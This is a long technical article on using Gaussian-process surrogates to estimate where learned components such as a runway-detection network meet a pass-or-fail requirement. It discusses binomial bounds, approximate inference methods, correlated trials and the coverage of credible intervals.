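# When to trust a surrogate model's estimate of where a learned component meets its requirement

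## Estimating where a learned component meets its requirement

A surrogate model is a quick-to-run statistical model that engineers fit to a limited number of slow or costly trials and then use in place of further trials. Surrogates are common in work with slow computer simulations, and engineers now also use them to test learned components. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules, such as a neural network that finds runways or pedestrians in camera images. It works better under some conditions than others, and testing it under all of them is impractical. From a few hundred trials, a surrogate estimates the chance of success under every condition, including untested ones, and how uncertain each estimate is. Engineers use both to judge where the component is good enough to use.

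### A runway detector in a simulator

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that locates the runway in images from an aircraft's front-facing camera. They generated the images with the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the glide slope angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Each run ended in a detection or a miss. They fitted a surrogate to 999 runs to map the regions of failure, and used it to estimate the probability of a miss on a typical approach at 0.0058. The results were used to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Because the surrogate was fitted to simulator runs, its estimate can at best be accurate for the simulator. Moss and colleagues caution that the simulator may not match reality, and suggest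 flying a sample of the safe approaches to compare.

An operating condition x is one setting under which engineers test the component, represented as a point in a bounded d-dimensional space. In the X-Plane study, d is 2. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the aircraft's position by three numbers (distance along the track, vertical path angle, and lateral path angle) and keeps all other conditions ideal, with clear daylight, no fog, and the whole runway in view.

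A requirement is a rule that sorts each trial into pass or fail. For Moss and colleagues, a pass is a detection. *LARD 2.0* (2026) points out that the detector's output is then used to detect corners and estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. A badly placed box could make both less accurate, so other users might require more than a detection. *ScenicProver* (2025) uses a more formal kind of requirement, the assume-guarantee contract, which pairs a promise with the circumstances in which it applies. A run satisfies the contract if the promise holds whenever the circumstances do. Runs outside those circumstances therefore count as passes, which can inflate the total.

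The satisfaction function p(x) is the true probability that the component meets its requirement at condition x. The name comes from *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti, 2014), which defines the function for random models of interacting populations. There, it maps each setting of the model's parameters to the probability that a random run makes a given logical formula true.

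For a detector, the randomness comes from details of the scene that x leaves out, such as cloud, time of day or the choice of airport. If x fixed every detail, the image would be the same each time and p(x) would be 0 or 1. Otherwise, p(x) is an average over the omitted details, and it shifts if the engineer changes their distribution.

The requirement level τ is the lowest acceptable value of p(x), here 0.95. Engineers want to know the region where p(x) ≥ τ, which a single overall success rate cannot show. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, compared one global failure rate with separate rates for each driving situation, using an object detector trained on road images. They found that the global rate hid local weaknesses in detecting people and gaps in the data.

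### What one condition costs

Suppose engineers run n independent trials at a single condition and all of them pass. If the true probability there is p, a clean record has probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that probability equals 0.05, since any smaller p would make the clean record rarer than one in twenty. Solving gives

p = 0.05^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, 20 passes in 20 trials show only that the probability of passing is at least 0.86. If every trial passes, 58 trials raise that bound to 0.9497, just short of the required 0.95, and 59 raise it to 0.9505. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) rearranges the formula for people designing tests of contraband detectors, giving the minimum number of trials as log(1 − confidence) / log(required probability), rounded up. Here the ratio is 58.4, so the test needs 59 trials.

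The test takes 59 trials if none fails and 93 if one does. A component whose true probability of success is 0.97, above the requirement, gets through 59 trials without a failure only about 17% of the time. Engineers would need roughly 600 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that this component meets the requirement.

Those 59 trials cover only one condition. Ten values of each of four factors make 10,000 conditions, which would require 590,000 trials. Running that many trials is even harder on hardware. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on three table-top tasks while varying the object's position, the table height and the camera's viewpoint. They ran all 2,331 feasible combinations once each, at about a minute per run, or about 39 hours in total. Running each combination 59 times would take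 95 days around the clock.

### Borrowing from the neighbours

The solution is to let trials at one condition count as evidence about nearby conditions. Suppose a detector passes 20 out of 20 trials at each of three neighbouring fog densities. If p is the same at all three, there are 60 passes in 60 trials and the lower bound is 0.951. If p may differ freely between them, each density has only its own 20 passes and a lower bound of 0.86. The data are the same in both cases, so the higher bound comes entirely from the assumption that neighbouring conditions behave alike.

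Herd and colleagues make the crudest form of that assumption. They divide the conditions into situations, such as rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night, and treat the failure probability as roughly constant within each. Gilliam and colleagues warn that a binomial test may be meaningless if the probability of detection changes during the test, and the same warning applies to a situation that mixes easy and hard conditions.

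A surrogate makes a weaker assumption, that p(x) changes gradually, and can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (Piho and Hillston, 2021) gives an example from an epidemic model. The reference surface used 2,000 simulated runs at each point of a 20-by-20 grid, or 800,000 in all. A surrogate fitted to 10 runs at each point of a 12-by-12 grid, or 1,440 in all, agreed well with it. Piho and Hillston state that the method loses some accuracy. The reference was also probably more precise than most users need, so comparing the run counts somewhat overstates the reduction.

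Bortolussi and colleagues proved that the assumption holds for models of that kind if the transition rates depend smoothly on the model's parameters and polynomially on its state. Under those conditions, the satisfaction function is infinitely differentiable. The theorem does not cover neural networks that process images, so engineers have to assume gradual change there or argue for it separately.

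### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. Here the variables are the values of a function f at different conditions. Because normal variables can take any value, f is a latent function that a link such as the logistic, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts to a probability between 0 and 1. With this link, a success probability of 0.95 corresponds to f = 2.94.

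Before any trials, the GP is a prior, a spread of curves that the engineer regards as plausible. The kernel k(x, x′) shapes that spread by fixing how strongly the values at two conditions go together. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2ℓ²),

where s² is the prior variance and ℓ is the lengthscale, roughly the distance one has to move before the function can change much. At a distance of one lengthscale the correlation is 0.61, at two it is 0.14 and at three 0.01. This kernel assumes extremely smooth functions. The Matérn family allows rougher ones, and Moss and colleagues chose a rough member of it so that the surrogate could follow sharper variation between neighbouring conditions.

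Trials turn the prior into a posterior. One can picture the process as drawing curves from the prior and throwing away those that disagree with the data, though in practice there is a formula. Let y be the list of n observed values, each equal to f plus normal noise of variance ν². Let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between the tested conditions, kₙ(x) the list of kernel values between x and each of them, and I the identity matrix. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior at x is normal, with

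mean μ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ y

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + ν²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations, with nearby trials generally getting the most weight. The variance is its prior value minus the part explained by the trials. If s² = 1 and ν² = 0.25, a single trial reduces the variance to 0.20 at the tested condition and to 0.71 one lengthscale away. Three lengthscales away, the variance is still almost exactly 1.

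The observations y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. As long as the kernel parameters and the noise level stay fixed, σ²(x) depends on where the engineers ran their trials, not on the results. Smooth results and erratic results at the same conditions therefore give the same reported uncertainty. Li and Wang (2025), in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, note that one can compute what the variance would be after a further trial without running the trial.

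Results can still affect the surrogate's variance in two ways. First, many users re-estimate the lengthscale from the data, as Liao and colleagues do after each round, which changes the variance. Second, pass-or-fail outcomes do not exactly fit the normal-noise model, and most methods that handle them properly let the outcomes affect the variance.

Gramacy's textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* calls the method nearly unbeatable when the relationship is fairly smooth and the signal is strong relative to the noise. In pass-or-fail testing near τ, the signal is weak relative to the noise. A single trial at p = 0.95 has a standard deviation of 0.22, while the difference that matters, say between 0.97 and 0.95, is 0.02.

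The posterior shows where uncertainty remains, so engineers can use it to pick the next trial, a method called active sampling. The simplest rule picks the condition with the largest variance. With a fixed kernel and fixed noise, the results don't affect which conditions this rule picks, so engineers could write the whole test plan in advance. Moss and colleagues combined three rules: one that explores, one that sharpens the predicted failure boundary, and one that samples inside it. Of their 999 runs, 571 were failures, whereas they would have expected about six from ordinary approaches. Liao and colleagues found that active sampling typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. They replayed recorded runs and measured a graded score rather than pass or fail.

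### What there is to trust

A small artificial case makes it easier to see what can go wrong. Let x be a single number from 0 to 1, for instance a rescaled fog density, and let τ = 0.95. Let p(x) be 0.97 everywhere except in a triangular dip centred at 0.62 and 0.02 wide, where it falls to 0.30:

p(x) = 0.97 − 0.67 · max(0, 1 − |x − 0.62| / 0.01).

The component fails its requirement between about 0.610 and 0.630, a little under 2% of the range. Its average success probability is 0.963, which is above τ.

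A surrogate that has missed the dip might return an estimate of 0.97, with an interval from 0.96 to 0.98, at every condition. Its mean error would be only 0.007, which would satisfy anyone who judges surrogates by their typical error, as Liao and colleagues do with one of their two measures.

The stated uncertainty is fine at x = 0.3 but badly wrong at x = 0.62. A check that averages over conditions would miss this, because it would find the truth inside the interval 98% of the time. Even an accurate interval applies to only one condition. For example, the shaded bands that Rasmussen and Williams plot around their curves cover two standard deviations either side of the mean, taken separately at each input. Containing the whole true curve with the same probability would require a wider, simultaneous band.

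The accepted region is the set of conditions that engineers declare good enough on the surrogate's evidence. Here it is the whole range, including the dip, so the component goes into service at x = 0.62, where it fails 70% of the time. Moss and colleagues checked whole regions on artificial problems with known answers, and the surrogate agreed with the truth on at least 99.8% of the space. They could not give such a figure for the runway detector because nobody knows its true boundary. By that measure, the surrogate that missed the dip would score 98%, so the choice of error measure for a region matters a good deal.

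A 95% confidence bound also differs from the bound of a 95% credible interval, even when both use the same data. Suppose a detector passes twenty out of twenty trials at one condition. One engineer computes the 95% confidence bound on the pass probability p and gets 0.86. The 95% describes her procedure, which gives a bound above the true p in at most one test campaign in twenty, whatever the true p is. A colleague starts from a prior. Earlier detectors of the same design did well, so he adopts the density 39p³⁸, which puts 86% of its weight above 0.95. Bayes' rule combines this with the twenty passes into a posterior density of 59p⁵⁸, and 95% of that lies above 0.9505. The range above 0.9505 is a credible interval, meaning a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. His arithmetic is correct, but his prior has the same effect as 39 additional passes, which is how many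 more the first engineer would need for her confidence bound to reach 0.95.

Suppose the true probability is p = 0.94. All twenty trials then succeed in 29% of campaigns, and each time he reports a 95% credible lower bound of 0.9505, which is above the true value. A single failure would have lowered his bound to about 0.92, below the true value. The coverage of his interval, meaning how often it contains this fixed true value over repeated data sets, is therefore 71%. Over many components whose true probabilities were distributed according to his prior, he would be right 95% of the time, because his errors on components just below 0.95 are averaged with results for components above it, where he is never wrong, but a coverage guarantee must also hold at 0.94.

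A Gaussian process (GP) surrogate estimates the component's pass rate at each condition using test results from neighbouring conditions as well as any from the condition itself. The kernel and its lengthscale determine how much the estimate depends on those neighbours.

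## From pass or fail trials to an interval for the success probability

A pass-or-fail trial does not fit the normal-noise model behind the GP formulas. Its outcome is a 1 or a 0 rather than a noisy value of f, and the variance of that outcome, p(1 − p), depends on p, the probability engineers want to estimate. The usual fix is to keep the GP for the latent function and replace the normal noise with a binomial distribution.

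### The observation model

Suppose engineers try N conditions, run mᵢ trials at condition xᵢ and count kᵢ passes. The model has three layers:

f ~ GP with mean zero and kernel k

p(xᵢ) = g(f(xᵢ))

kᵢ ~ Binomial(mᵢ, p(xᵢ)), independently given f.

The link g is either the logistic or the probit, Φ(f), which is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below f. They differ mainly in the tails. A success probability of 0.95 corresponds to f = 1.64 under the probit and 2.94 under the logistic, and 0.9999 corresponds to 3.72 and 9.21. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) point out in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* that the logistic penalises a badly predicted outcome less heavily than the probit. One surprising failure among many passes therefore tends to pull a probit surrogate down further than a logistic one.

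Bayes' rule gives the posterior density of the latent values at the tested conditions, up to a constant:

N(f; 0, K) · ∏ g(fᵢ)^kᵢ (1 − g(fᵢ))^(mᵢ − kᵢ).

The posterior over f would be normal if the noise were normal, but the binomial factors make it non-normal, and its normalizing constant is an N-dimensional integral with no formula. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a long series of samples from the posterior, can get arbitrarily close to the right answer but is slow. Most users instead approximate the posterior with a normal distribution over f.

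Applying the logistic function to the ends of an interval for f gives an interval for p. For example, if the approximate posterior for f at x has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.6, its central 95% runs from 2.32 to 4.68, so the interval for p runs from 0.911 to 0.991. Because the logistic function is increasing, the interval for p contains the same 95% of the posterior.

A surrogate also gives the probability that the next trial passes, which is the average of p over the posterior. With a probit link, this equals Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ and σ are the latent mean and standard deviation. Very different posteriors can give the same value. For example, the probability is 0.95 both when μ = 1.70 and σ = 0.25 and when μ = 2.33 and σ = 1, but the 95% interval for p is 0.89 to 0.99 in the first case and 0.64 to almost 1 in the second. Good predictions of single outcomes are therefore weak evidence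 that the intervals have the right width.

### Three normal approximations

Laplace's method finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal curve with the same curvature there. The fit does not use the posterior's shape away from the peak.

Expectation propagation (EP) approximates each condition's binomial factor with a normal one. For each condition in turn, it replaces the normal factor with the exact binomial factor, computes the resulting mean and variance of f at that condition, and adjusts the normal factor to reproduce them. It repeats this cycle until the normal factors stop changing.

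Variational inference picks the normal distribution q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/posterior) under q. This divergence grows sharply when q puts weight on values that are very unlikely under the posterior, so the best q tends to be too narrow.

Twenty passes in twenty trials at a single condition make a convenient test case because the posterior can be computed exactly. With a probit link and a standard normal prior on f, the prior on p is uniform between 0 and 1, so the posterior density of p is 21p²⁰.

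| | Mean of f | Standard deviation of f | 95% lower bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.89 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Laplace | 1.76 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Normal curve with the exact mean and variance (what EP aims for) | 1.89 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Variational | 1.88 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

All three approximate bounds are too low. The exact posterior of f has a long upper tail, and a symmetric curve puts some of that weight at the lower end instead. The variational bound is closest only because its narrowness offsets part of this error. So at a condition where nearly every trial passes, the approximation can err on the safe side by underestimating the success probability. With many correlated conditions, the errors are harder to predict and are better judged by experiment.

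### How the approximations compare

Nickisch and Rasmussen used long MCMC runs as their reference. One test was to tell handwritten threes from fives, with 767 training images and kernel parameters that made the posterior far from normal. EP's means and standard deviations agreed almost perfectly with MCMC's. Laplace's method understated both, and its predicted probabilities were much too close to 0.5. The variational method gave slightly narrow posteriors and slightly overconfident predictions. A variant that needs less computation, because it bounds each trial's likelihood separately, gave posteriors that were far too narrow. EP took about 10 times as long as Laplace's method, the variational method 150 times and MCMC more than 500 times.

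The Laplace approximation also worked well when the kernel parameters made the posterior nearly normal. In both settings, the normal approximations misclassified similar numbers of images, so comparing their error rates would not have revealed the difference in their uncertainty.

*Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) explains why the Laplace approximation does badly. Each outcome makes the latent values that disagree with it less probable, so the posterior is skewed. With hundreds of latent values, the posterior's peak stays near zero while most of the probability lies far from the peak. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the peak, so it is in the wrong place and its predictions are too cautious.

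*Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) gives the same ranking for classification, with MCMC first, then EP, then Laplace. For one kind of count data, though, it reports that Laplace and EP were practically as good as MCMC. That should encourage engineers who run many trials at each condition, since 47 passes in 50 trials constrain f on both sides, while a single pass is evidence only against low values.

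Variational methods have nevertheless become popular. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that they usually capture the posterior covariance better than Laplace, and *A Framework for Interdomain and Multioutput Gaussian Processes* (2020) prefers them to EP mainly for convenience and theoretical guarantees. They also scale well, because a sparse variational method summarises the data through a smaller set of M inducing points and takes time roughly proportional to M³, whereas exact GP algebra takes time proportional to N³.

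All these comparisons measure how close an approximation comes to the exact posterior. They don't show whether the exact posterior's interval contains the true p, and checking that requires problems where p is known.

### Smoothed model checking

Ordinary statistical model checking simulates a random model many times at one parameter setting to estimate the probability that a formula holds there. Bortolussi and colleagues estimate the whole satisfaction function, which gives this probability at every parameter setting. Their method, smoothed model checking, uses a probit link, binomial counts, the Gaussian kernel and EP. It relies on their proof that the function is smooth for the models they consider.

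In their simplest test, the true probability can be calculated exactly. Events arrive at random at a rate between 0.5 and 5, and the formula holds if fewer than four arrive in one unit of time. The true probability falls from nearly 1 to about 0.3 as the rate rises. They placed trials at 46 rates, fixed the kernel parameters in advance and repeated each experiment on twenty data sets.

| Trials per rate | Trials in all | Typical error in p | True values inside the 95% interval |
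|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.10 | 89% |
| 5 | 230 | 0.08 | 93.7% |
| 10 | 460 | 0.06 | 95.2% |

The typical error here is the root mean square error. Without smoothing, engineers would have needed about 34 trials per rate to match the accuracy of the last row. The coverage is encouraging, but the conditions favor it because the function changes gradually and the lengthscale suits it.

The epidemic model is harder. The infection and recovery rates both vary, and the formula holds if the infection dies out between times 100 and 120. Bortolussi and colleagues ran 10 simulations at each point of a 16-by-16 grid and compared the resulting estimates with reference values from 5,000 simulations per point. Over ten repetitions, the estimates differed from the reference values by 3.7% on average, and the reference values fell outside the 95% interval 4.7% of the time.

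The 4.7% is almost exactly the nominal 5%. However, the surrogate underestimated the probability at high infection rates, where the true surface is steep. The paper attributes this to the GP's assumption that the function varies in the same way everywhere. On a grid of 256 points, 4.7% is about 12, and the average does not show whether those 12 are scattered at random or lined up along the slope.

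Piho and Hillston later applied a sparse variational GP to the epidemic model. With 400 training points, the sparse approximation raised the mean error from 0.042 to 0.049 and cut inference time by about four fifths. They did not measure interval coverage.

*Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the intervals in a larger comparison of the original EP method, a sparse variational GP and a Bayesian neural network, which puts a probability distribution on the network's weights. It used 1,000 fresh simulations at each test point as the reference. Its "accuracy" is the share of test points at which the surrogate's 95% credible interval overlaps the reference's 95% confidence interval. Each cell in the table gives the average width of the credible interval, then this accuracy. The relay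 is a model of a chain of signalling proteins.

| Problem | Training trials | EP | Sparse variational GP | Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 1 parameter (infection rate) | 500 × 50 | 0.044, 100% | 0.032, 98.8% | 0.097, 100% |
| Epidemic, 2 parameters | 2,500 × 50 | 0.042, 72.8% | 0.019, 85.8% | 0.047, 92.3% |
| Relay, 3 parameters | 8,000 × 20 | 0.340, 99.8% | 0.030, 93.7% | 0.121, 100% |
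| Relay, 4 parameters | 10,000 × 20 | 0.682, 99.0% | 0.030, 93.7% | 0.150, 99.9% |

Overlap is easier to achieve than coverage, because two intervals can overlap even when the true value lies outside one of them. Wider intervals also overlap more easily. On the four-parameter relay, an overlap of 99% means very little, because EP's intervals span two thirds of the range from 0 to 1. EP's typical error there is 0.106, against 0.024 for the sparse GP.

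EP appears to do worse on the two-parameter epidemic than it did in the original study, even though the surrogate had about fifty times as many trials. One possible reason is that more data shrinks the interval without removing the error on the steep slope, so more true values fall outside it. Another possible reason is how the measure treats probabilities near 0. If all 1,000 reference runs fail, the reference interval shrinks to the single point 0. A GP with a probit link never gives a probability of exactly 0, so even an excellent surrogate would count as wrong there. Large parts of this surface are close to 0, so the 72.8% probably makes EP look worse than it is.

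The evidence against the sparse GP is more consistent. On randomly generated models with 2 to 20 parameters, its overlap was around 60%, with intervals about 0.03 wide. The neural network had similar errors, but its intervals were about 0.1 wide and its overlap was around 95%. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues blame the sparse approximation for the GP's overconfidence. EP, which tracks the exact posterior best, ran out of memory above four parameters. It may therefore be unusable for a component with about six operating conditions, and the sparse GP that would replace it may well report intervals that are too narrow.

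### Pass and fail as two fixed numbers

The runway detector study took a shortcut around the binomial model. Moss and colleagues converted each outcome into a number and fitted an ordinary GP to the numbers. The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so they first moved the labels inwards to ε and 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01 and no further scaling, a pass and a failure become 4.6 and −4.6. They used the Matérn-1/2 kernel,

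k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ),

with s and ℓ both fixed at about 0.905, and assumed no observation noise.

On three artificial test problems, each with two conditions, the estimated overall probability of failure was within 1% of the truth after 999 trials. The same surrogate fitted to a space-filling sample of equal size (a Latin hypercube) was off by 45%, 24% and 10%. In a shorter experiment with 90 trials on a problem with two separate failure regions, choosing trials by the boundary-sharpening rule alone gave an error of 94%, while using all three selection rules gave 4%.

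On the detector, the estimate settled after just over 400 of the 999 runs, and the surrogate showed several separate failure regions. To get the published miss probability of 0.0058, Moss and colleagues laid a 500-by-500 grid over the two conditions, marked each point where the surrogate's predicted chance of failure was 0.5 or more, and summed the marked points, weighting each by how often an aircraft would be there. They used the GP's standard deviation to help choose the trials but not to calculate this sum, and they published the figure without an interval.

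The GP's standard deviation does not measure uncertainty about p. Without a noise term, the GP passes exactly through every label, so its standard deviation at a tested condition is zero. After one pass, the surrogate puts the success probability there at 1 with no uncertainty, whereas the 95% lower confidence bound from one pass is 0.05. If engineers repeat the trial and get a failure, the GP cannot fit both labels, because no function takes two values at one point.

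Away from the tested conditions, the standard deviation measures distance from the nearest trials, in units that depend on s. It is 0.72 at half a lengthscale from a single passing trial. With ε = 0.01, the predicted f there is 2.79, which is 3.9 standard deviations from the failure boundary at f = 0. Reducing ε to 0.001 increases this to 5.8 standard deviations, even though ε is an arbitrary constant and the evidence is the same.

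Nickisch and Rasmussen include a close relative of this approach, regression on the labels, in their comparison and treat it as a heuristic. The approach clearly worked for steering a search for failures. It also makes more sense if the simulator returns the same image for the same two numbers, since each outcome is then certain and only the location of the boundary is unknown. For a random component, the cut-off at 0.5 would also be a problem, since a condition with a 40% failure rate would count as safe.

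### When the trials are not independent draws

The binomial model assumes that the trials at a condition are independent and have the same chance of success. Bortolussi and colleagues could rely on this because they ran a new simulation for each trial. But test engineers often reuse scenes or random seeds. For example, they might render one airport and take twenty images of it with different sensor noise, or run every condition with the same list of seeds.

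Suppose a detector passes every trial in 90% of scenes and half the trials in the other 10%. Its true success probability is 0.95. Engineers pick three scenes at random and run 20 trials in each. The variance of the pass rate between scenes is 0.0225, and a single trial's total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so two trials in the same scene have a correlation of ρ = 0.0225/0.0475 = 0.47. With n trials in groups of m, the effective sample size is

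n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 60 / (1 + 19 × 0.47) ≈ 6.

The sixty trials estimate the average about as precisely as six independent trials would. Sixty independent trials would all pass 4.6% of the time, but these all pass whenever the three scenes are easy, which happens in 73% of campaigns. When all sixty pass, the engineers compute a 95% lower bound of 0.951, which is above the true value. Running one trial in each of sixty scenes would reduce the 73% to 4.6% without adding trials.

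A GP does not correct for this dependence between trials, and can hide it. If engineers use the same three scenes at every fog density, a lucky choice of scenes raises the observed pass rate at all of them. Neighbouring conditions then agree, and their agreement counts as evidence for the inflated rate in the surrogate. Repeated batches can reveal the problem. If trials were independent, the number of passes in a batch of 20 would have a variance of 0.95, but here the variance from one scene to the next is 9.5. This check is impossible with only one trial per condition.

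Pass rates can also vary within a nominal condition without any such correlation. Suppose "rain" is half drizzle, where the detector always passes, and half downpours, where it passes 90% of the time. If each trial samples its weather independently, the number of passes is binomial with p = 0.95 and the interval is valid, but only for the pass rate over this mixture. The pass rate in downpours is still 0.90. If all the trials take place on the same afternoon, their outcomes are also correlated because they share the same weather.

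The extreme case is a deterministic component, for which x and the seed determine the image. The binomial model would count twenty identical passes as twenty pieces of evidence and report a lower bound of 0.86 on the success probability, although the engineers have learned the result of only one trial.

For such a component, even without repeats, a surrogate prediction of 0.95 near the sharp edge between p(x) = 0 and p(x) = 1 means that, given the model, there is a 95% chance that this condition lies on the passing side. It does not mean that 95% of runs there would pass, so comparing it with τ does not test whether the component meets the requirement. Fitting a GP to such an edge also tends to make the latent values large in magnitude, and Nickisch and Rasmussen found that Laplace's method performed worst in that setting.

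## How often Bayesian credible intervals contain the true function

Whether a surrogate has "95% coverage" depends on which conditions and which functions go into the figure.

### Four kinds of coverage

Let C(x) be the surrogate's 95% credible interval at condition x, and let P_f denote probability over repeated test campaigns on one component with latent function f. The coverage at x for this fixed function is

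P_f( f(x) ∈ C(x) ).

Engineers who want to know whether a detector is safe at fog density 0.62 need credible intervals that contain the true function at x = 0.62 a high proportion of the time. This proportion is the same for p as for f.

Prior-averaged coverage is how often an interval contains the true value, averaged over functions drawn from the prior. For 95% credible intervals, it is 95% under any prior if the posterior is exact. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that for a fixed true function, credible intervals typically have only asymptotic guarantees. An engineer could draw functions from her GP prior, simulate trials and find that her intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. This would test her software, but not whether real components resemble draws from her prior.

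Condition-averaged coverage keeps the function fixed and averages over a grid of conditions. The 95.2% that Bortolussi and colleagues found in their simplest test is of this kind. Simultaneous coverage is the probability that the intervals contain the function at every condition at once:

P_f( f(x) ∈ C(x) for all x ).

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) measures both pointwise and simultaneous coverage, using a grid of 100 points and 50 simulated data sets. It averages the coverage of pointwise bands over the grid, but counts a data set as a success for simultaneous bands only if the band contains the true function at all 100 points.

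Condition-averaged and simultaneous coverage can differ greatly. Suppose a surrogate's intervals have 99% coverage at 96 of 100 conditions and 0% at the other four, which are adjacent and lie in a dip where the component performs worst. The condition-averaged coverage is 0.96 × 99% ≈ 95%, which matches the nominal level, but the simultaneous coverage is 0%.

### Smoothing bias

Such a pattern is likely because surrogates smooth the function they estimate. Suppose p(x) is 0.98 everywhere except in a V-shaped valley between x = 0.5 and x = 0.7, where it falls to 0.94 at the centre. A simple surrogate estimates p(0.6) by the pass rate of all trials between 0.5 and 0.7. The average of p over that window is 0.96, so the estimate is 0.02 too high on average, however many trials the engineers run. The usual 95% interval, ±1.96 standard deviations, accounts only for random variation in the trial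 results.

| Trials over the whole range | Trials in the window | Standard deviation | Bias in standard deviations | Coverage at x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 47% |
| 8,000 | 1,600 | 0.005 | 4.1 | 2% |

More trials narrow the interval around the wrong value. With 8,000 trials, its lower end is above 0.95 in about half of campaigns, and the engineers then accept a condition where the true probability is 0.94.

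A GP's posterior mean is also a weighted average of nearby observations, but its effective window narrows as trials accumulate. The posterior variance partly allows for bias. With normal noise and a fixed kernel, it equals the sampling variance of the posterior mean plus the squared bias averaged over functions drawn from the prior. This allowance is therefore the same whether the true function is flat at x or has a valley there. Smoothing lowers peaks and raises dips, so the surrogate overestimates performance at a dip, where a component is most likely to fail.

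Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, turned this into a formula. Let b be the bias of the posterior mean at x divided by its sampling standard deviation, and let r be the posterior standard deviation divided by the same quantity. For large samples, the coverage of a 95% interval is approximately

Φ(1.96r + b) − Φ(−1.96r + b).

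With r = 1 this gives the percentages in the table above. For a GP, r is greater than 1 because of the allowance for average bias. The proof assumes a known noise level and a Matérn-type kernel whose smoothness the user sets in advance.

What happens as the sample grows depends on how that smoothness compares with the true function's:

- If the true function is smoother than the prior assumes, b goes to zero and the coverage settles above 95%. It tends to 97.6% for a prior of smoothness 2 and 96.9% for smoothness 3.
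- If the two match, the coverage can tend to any value between 0 and 1, depending on the function.
- If the prior is too smooth, there is always some function for which b grows without limit and the coverage tends to zero at every x.

In a condition-averaged figure, slight overcoverage on the smooth parts can offset a complete failure elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for simultaneous bands and tested it on a rough curve, with 1,000 simulated data sets at each sample size. Nominal 90% bands contained the whole curve in at least 99% of data sets with a very rough Matérn prior, but in none with a smoother prior (Matérn parameter 1.2), whether there were 200, 500 or 2,000 observations. The mismatch between the smoother prior and the curve was severe, but users often choose Matérn parameters of 1.5 or 2.5, which assume even more smoothness.

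A surrogate's estimate of an overall average can be trustworthy even when the surrogate is wrong at a dip in the function. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) studies GP-style estimates of integrals. Asymptotically, its credible intervals contain the true integral at least as often as their nominal level if the bias is small relative to the standard deviation. The paper verifies this condition for both Matérn and Gaussian weights. The intervals also require the noise level or a consistent estimate of it.

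### A Gaussian kernel with a fitted lengthscale

Engineers rarely know how smooth p(x) is, so they fit the lengthscale to the data. The usual method maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data averaged over all functions in the prior. Hadji and Szabó (2021), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, studied this method with a slightly modified Gaussian kernel.

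They write the function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency with coefficients f₁, f₂, and so on. Each coefficient is observed with noise of variance 1/n, an idealised version of regression with n observations. The prior variance of coefficient i is e^(−i/a)/a, where a larger a corresponds to a shorter lengthscale. Their credible set is a ball containing every function whose root mean square distance from the posterior mean is below a certain radius, chosen so that the ball holds 95% of the posterior probability.

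The main theorem concerns self-similar functions, for which fᵢ² stays between m/i^(1+2β) and M/i^(1+2β) at every frequency i, for some smoothness β and positive constants m and M. For all of these functions, the ball's coverage tends to zero as n grows. Giving the lengthscale its own prior instead of fitting it does not prevent this, and neither does multiplying the radius by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n).

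The reason is again smoothing bias. Above a frequency of about a·log n, the prior variance is so small that the posterior keeps the coefficients close to zero with almost no uncertainty. The squared radius of the ball is roughly a·log n/n, while missing the true function's high frequencies adds about (a·log n)^(−2β) to the squared error. At the fitted value of a, this added error exceeds the squared radius by a factor of order log n, so the truth lies outside the ball. If the true coefficients also decay exponentially, as they do for analytic functions, widening the ball by a constant factor makes the coverage tend to one.

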